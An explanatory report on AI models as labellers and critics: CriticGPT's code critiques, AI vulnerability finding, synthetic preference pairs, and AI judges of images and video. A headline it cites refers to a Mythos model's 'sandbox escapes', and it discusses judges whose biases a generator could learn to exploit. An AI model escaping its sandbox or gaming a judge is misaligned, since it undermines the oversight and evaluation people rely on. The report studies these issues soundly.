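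The result for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same 63% as CriticGPT's win rate against ChatGPT.

CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial complaints far more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques with more comments catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its reward score plus a bonus for each comment. They don't know which balance would produce the best labels.

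In another test, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had already written. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These joint critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the contractors' own, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false comments from critiques in which CriticGPT had already found the bugs. A second contractor preferred the joint critique to an unaided contractor's more than 60% of the time.

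The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had criticised a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of all the answers, the same share a second person found unaided. It would still have saved work by showing reviewers which quarter to look at.

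OpenAI did not test whether a generator trained on the assisted labels wrote better code, because this would have been too expensive. The programs were also short, and none had flaws spread over several files.

### From spelling mistakes to real vulnerabilities

In early 2025, an AI reviewer working alone could be almost useless for finding security flaws. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested GitHub Copilot's new review feature on code from seven collections, which contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling or minor style points. On 1,011 files of WebGoat, an application with deliberate flaws for teaching security, its only comment was about a typing error. It made no comments on 878 files of a network-analysis program written in C.

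The results also changed when the researchers repeated a review. Copilot made no comments on one JavaScript project the first time and seven the second, a few of them about security.

The researchers did not tell the feature to look for vulnerabilities, and human reviewers also miss flaws when nobody mentions security. The feature also skipped an important configuration file in a mobile application because it did not support the file type, though Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in that file when asked to review it. Some of the failure therefore came from how the product worked and what the researchers asked it to do.

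Models did much better when researchers asked about security directly. *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) covers 2,315 pieces of code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. Static analysers and manual review confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 detected 46 of them, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and GPT-5 detected 44, or about 80% each. In October 2024, GPT-4o had detected 18 of 32 (56%). The two sets of flaws differ, so better models may not account for all of the gain. The researchers manually reviewed only code that an analyser had flagged, so the figures don't cover flaws that analysers miss.

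Leading models now find real vulnerabilities in widely used software faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In six months, Anthropic's models reported more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software projects, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck.

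Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that the US government has also confirmed that tests of Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in the government's secret systems. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

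Comparing two short programs should be easier than searching a large project, because the labeller already knows where to look. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a test built from nine bugs that Mythos had found. Several other models could identify each bug when pointed to it and told what to look for. Finding the bug without that help is the harder part of the test.

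According to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026), Anthropic requires human review when companies use the model for security audits. Reviewers can catch false alarms by testing whether a reported flaw is real. But a reviewer who reads only the model's reports doesn't see the code in which it found no flaws, so developers also need experts to check some of that code.

### Preference pairs without people

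For some kinds of flaw, a developer can label which of two programs is safer without a human or AI judge. They can run a static analyser or a set of security tests on both and prefer the one with fewer failures. They can also add a flaw to a sound program, so that the right label is known from the start.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* used the latter method. The researchers took solutions to programming-contest problems, which rarely involve security, and inserted vulnerabilities with an existing technique. This gave them 3,145 pairs of sound and flawed solutions. They trained six small models, with one to seven billion parameters, on these pairs in different ways and measured how often the models wrote secure code on a separate benchmark.

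| Training | Secure code, average of six models |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| DPO on the pairs | 74.6% |
| Imitating the sound programs only | 86.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 87.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from showing the models good examples. Comparing each good example with a flawed version, which is what makes the pair a preference label, added almost nothing.

The researchers explain this with a model that can write three programs. At first, it writes programs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only preference label is for program 1 over program 2. DPO reaches a perfect score as soon as the probability of program 2 is zero, even if the probability of program 1 has fallen to 0.2 and program 3's has risen to 0.8. Imitation reaches a perfect score only when the model always writes program 1. If program 3 contains a different vulnerability, DPO could therefore make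 the model's code less secure without violating the label.

Tests can supply correctness labels in the same way. The researchers ranked solutions by the tests they passed, giving more credit for tests that few other solutions passed, and paired the best with the worst. The largest Qwen model solved 20.8% of problems within five attempts before training on 3,868 of these pairs, 25.4% after training with DPO, and 27.0% after training with imitation.

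These security labels cover only flaws that the insertion technique can produce. The five most common types in the benchmark include weak hashing and passwords written directly into the code, which a reader can often spot in a single line. Contest problems have no customers or permissions, so the pairs contain no examples of missing permission checks or flaws that depend on another file. Labels from analysers and security tests likewise omit any flaws those methods miss.

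The security results also lack a figure for how many of the same programs worked. A program that does nothing is secure, so training on security labels alone could reward useless code.

### How far AI judges agree with people about images and video

Researchers usually measure AI judges of images and video by how often they choose the same output as people. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Omni-RewardBench, a set of 3,725 pairs covering nine tasks. Three doctoral students labelled each pair against a written criterion that specifies which quality the judge should compare. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. For the three tasks that involve generating images, professional labellers earning $85 an hour gave their overall preference.

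The table shows agreement for the best general-purpose model in each study. Both models are now old, so current ones probably do better.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ties | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without ties | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 76.7% | 88.3% | – |
| Images from text | 61.7% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Image editing | 65.9% | 72.5% | 74.9% |
| Video from text | 64.3% | 72.5% | – |
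| Text mixed with images | – | – | 76.4% |
| Reasoning with images | – | – | 79.5% |
| All tasks tested | 66.5% | 76.7% | 76.3% |

Claude agreed with people much more often about text than about images or video. Its scores fell by 7 to 12 points on these tasks when it also had to identify ties. A developer using such a judge should therefore check whether it picks a winner when people see no difference.

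The two studies can't be compared directly, because Hu and colleagues removed easy pairs. Nine AI judges voted on each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if at least 90% of the votes agreed. They then discarded about half of the pairs that people had labelled, mainly those on which the labellers disagreed or were undecided. On the remaining pairs, people agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The first filter lowers the AI judges' scores and the second raises the human score, so the 20-point gap between them is larger than it would be on ordinary pairs.

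Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different image generators but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. Developers usually train a generator on pairs of its own outputs, so the lower figure is more relevant. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), agreement was lowest on WISE, a set of requests that require background knowledge, where no judge exceeded 66%.

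Older reward models trained on human labels did badly on new images. HPSv2, which was trained on the HPDv2 labels, agreed with human labels more often than any other judge on the text-to-image pairs in Omni-RewardBench, at 73.7% with ties excluded. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, it scored 54.7%, close to chance. Multimodal RewardBench 2 excludes easy pairs, which explains part of the drop, and its newer image generators may explain more of it. Omni-RewardBench also takes some of its images from HPDv2, which may have raised the model's score there.

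Overlap between training and test data can inflate a model's benchmark score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) examined a benchmark in which 326 test pairs also appeared in a popular training set. Models trained on that set scored 80% on those pairs, while models not trained on them scored 60% to 64%. The lead disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues replaced human video labellers with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. GPT-4V scored 54,000 clips for quality and match with the request, and the researchers used these scores to create the 135,000 preference labels in the VideoPrefer dataset. In an earlier check, GPT-4V had agreed with people 69.65% of the time. The researchers compare this with agreement of about 70% between qualified people, but that figure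 comes from other datasets, and the check covered only the match with the request.

Their reward models are better evidence. Averaged over three sets of human labels, a model trained on GPT-4V's labels predicted people's choices 66.4% of the time, and one trained on human labels did so 65.8% of the time. Training on both raised accuracy to 67.5%. The model trained on human labels should have had an advantage, because its training labels came from the same three datasets as the test. For these clips, AI labels were evidently about as useful as human ones.

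Training on AI preferences can also produce video that people like. *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (2024) used Gemini's judgements for training, and both people and AI models rated the resulting videos best. AI models' written criticism of video has been less reliable. *Retrieval, Refinement, and Ranking for Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) found that this criticism often included too many corrections or strayed from the original request.

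### Do judges share the generator's blind spots?

The case for replacing labellers with AI models is strongest where flaws follow known patterns. On the security pairs in CodePrefBench, for example, the best AI model did far better than the human developers. An AI judge can also apply the same instructions to every program without getting tired.

An AI judge may miss flaws that the generator introduces, because both learned from similar data. Suppose 1,000 programs include 200 with a familiar flaw and 100 with an unfamiliar one. The judge detects 90% of the familiar flaws and none of the unfamiliar ones. If training on its labels removes every familiar flaw, the judge will detect no flaws, although 100 programs are still vulnerable.

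A human reviewer who finds far fewer flaws than the judge could still help. If a person independently finds 30% of the familiar flaws and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, that is 75 flaws, compared with the judge's 180. Together they find 201, including 15 of a kind that the judge never reports. But this benefit depends on the person catching flaws that the judge misses, and in the holiday experiment most human reviewers also missed the unfamiliar flaw.

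The evidence on whether models overlook their own mistakes is mixed. Belozerov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often classified their own vulnerable code as secure. However, the newer models in *Broken by Default* detected most of their own proven flaws when prompted for a security review. A model that introduces a vulnerability while writing a feature may therefore detect it in a review. The flaws that the models still missed would be the more serious problem in training, because a labelling model that missed the same flaws would leave them unlabelled.

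In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, every AI judge tested favoured answers with images on average. GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred an answer with an image to one without, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the answer without an image. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was smaller, at 17.9 points. A generator trained on such labels would learn to add images whether or not they helped.

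Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to correct this. A majority vote over nine answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for the Qwen models.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 may leave out the pairs that AI judges get most wrong. If nearly all nine AI judges preferred the same image, the researchers treated the pair as easy and removed it before any person saw it. This would also remove pairs on which all the judges made the same mistake. Hu and colleagues argue that the variety of judges and the high agreement threshold limit the bias. Having people label a random sample of the discarded pairs would show how often the judges had agreed on the wrong answer.

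### When people defer to the model

Adding a person helps only if they are willing to overrule the model. OpenAI reports that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about problems that CriticGPT had invented, but does not say how often. Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT also contained more invented problems than those by contractors working alone, so the contractors must have believed or missed some of CriticGPT's false comments.

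The form may have contributed to this, because CriticGPT's comments were already filled in. A contractor had to delete a false comment to reject it but could accept it by doing nothing. Contractors could also see the critique when they marked down "flawless" answers, so deference could explain some of those ratings too. Belozerov and colleagues warn that models can confidently state wrong information about security, which is a particular risk for less experienced developers.

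The contractors did, however, delete many of CriticGPT's comments, which made their critiques more accurate than the model's. People can also distrust AI too much. In the experiment with security repairs, students more often abandoned the repair they had chosen when told that an AI model had written it, although the AI was presented as the author of the code, not as an adviser.

Developers could measure how much labellers defer to a model by asking them to judge each pair before and after they see the model's critique. Some critiques should describe a real flaw and others a false one. The share of labellers who drop a correct answer after a false critique measures the harm, and the share who correct a wrong answer after a true one measures the benefit. Keeping both answers would also preserve an independent human label, which developers need to notice when the model's advice gets worse.
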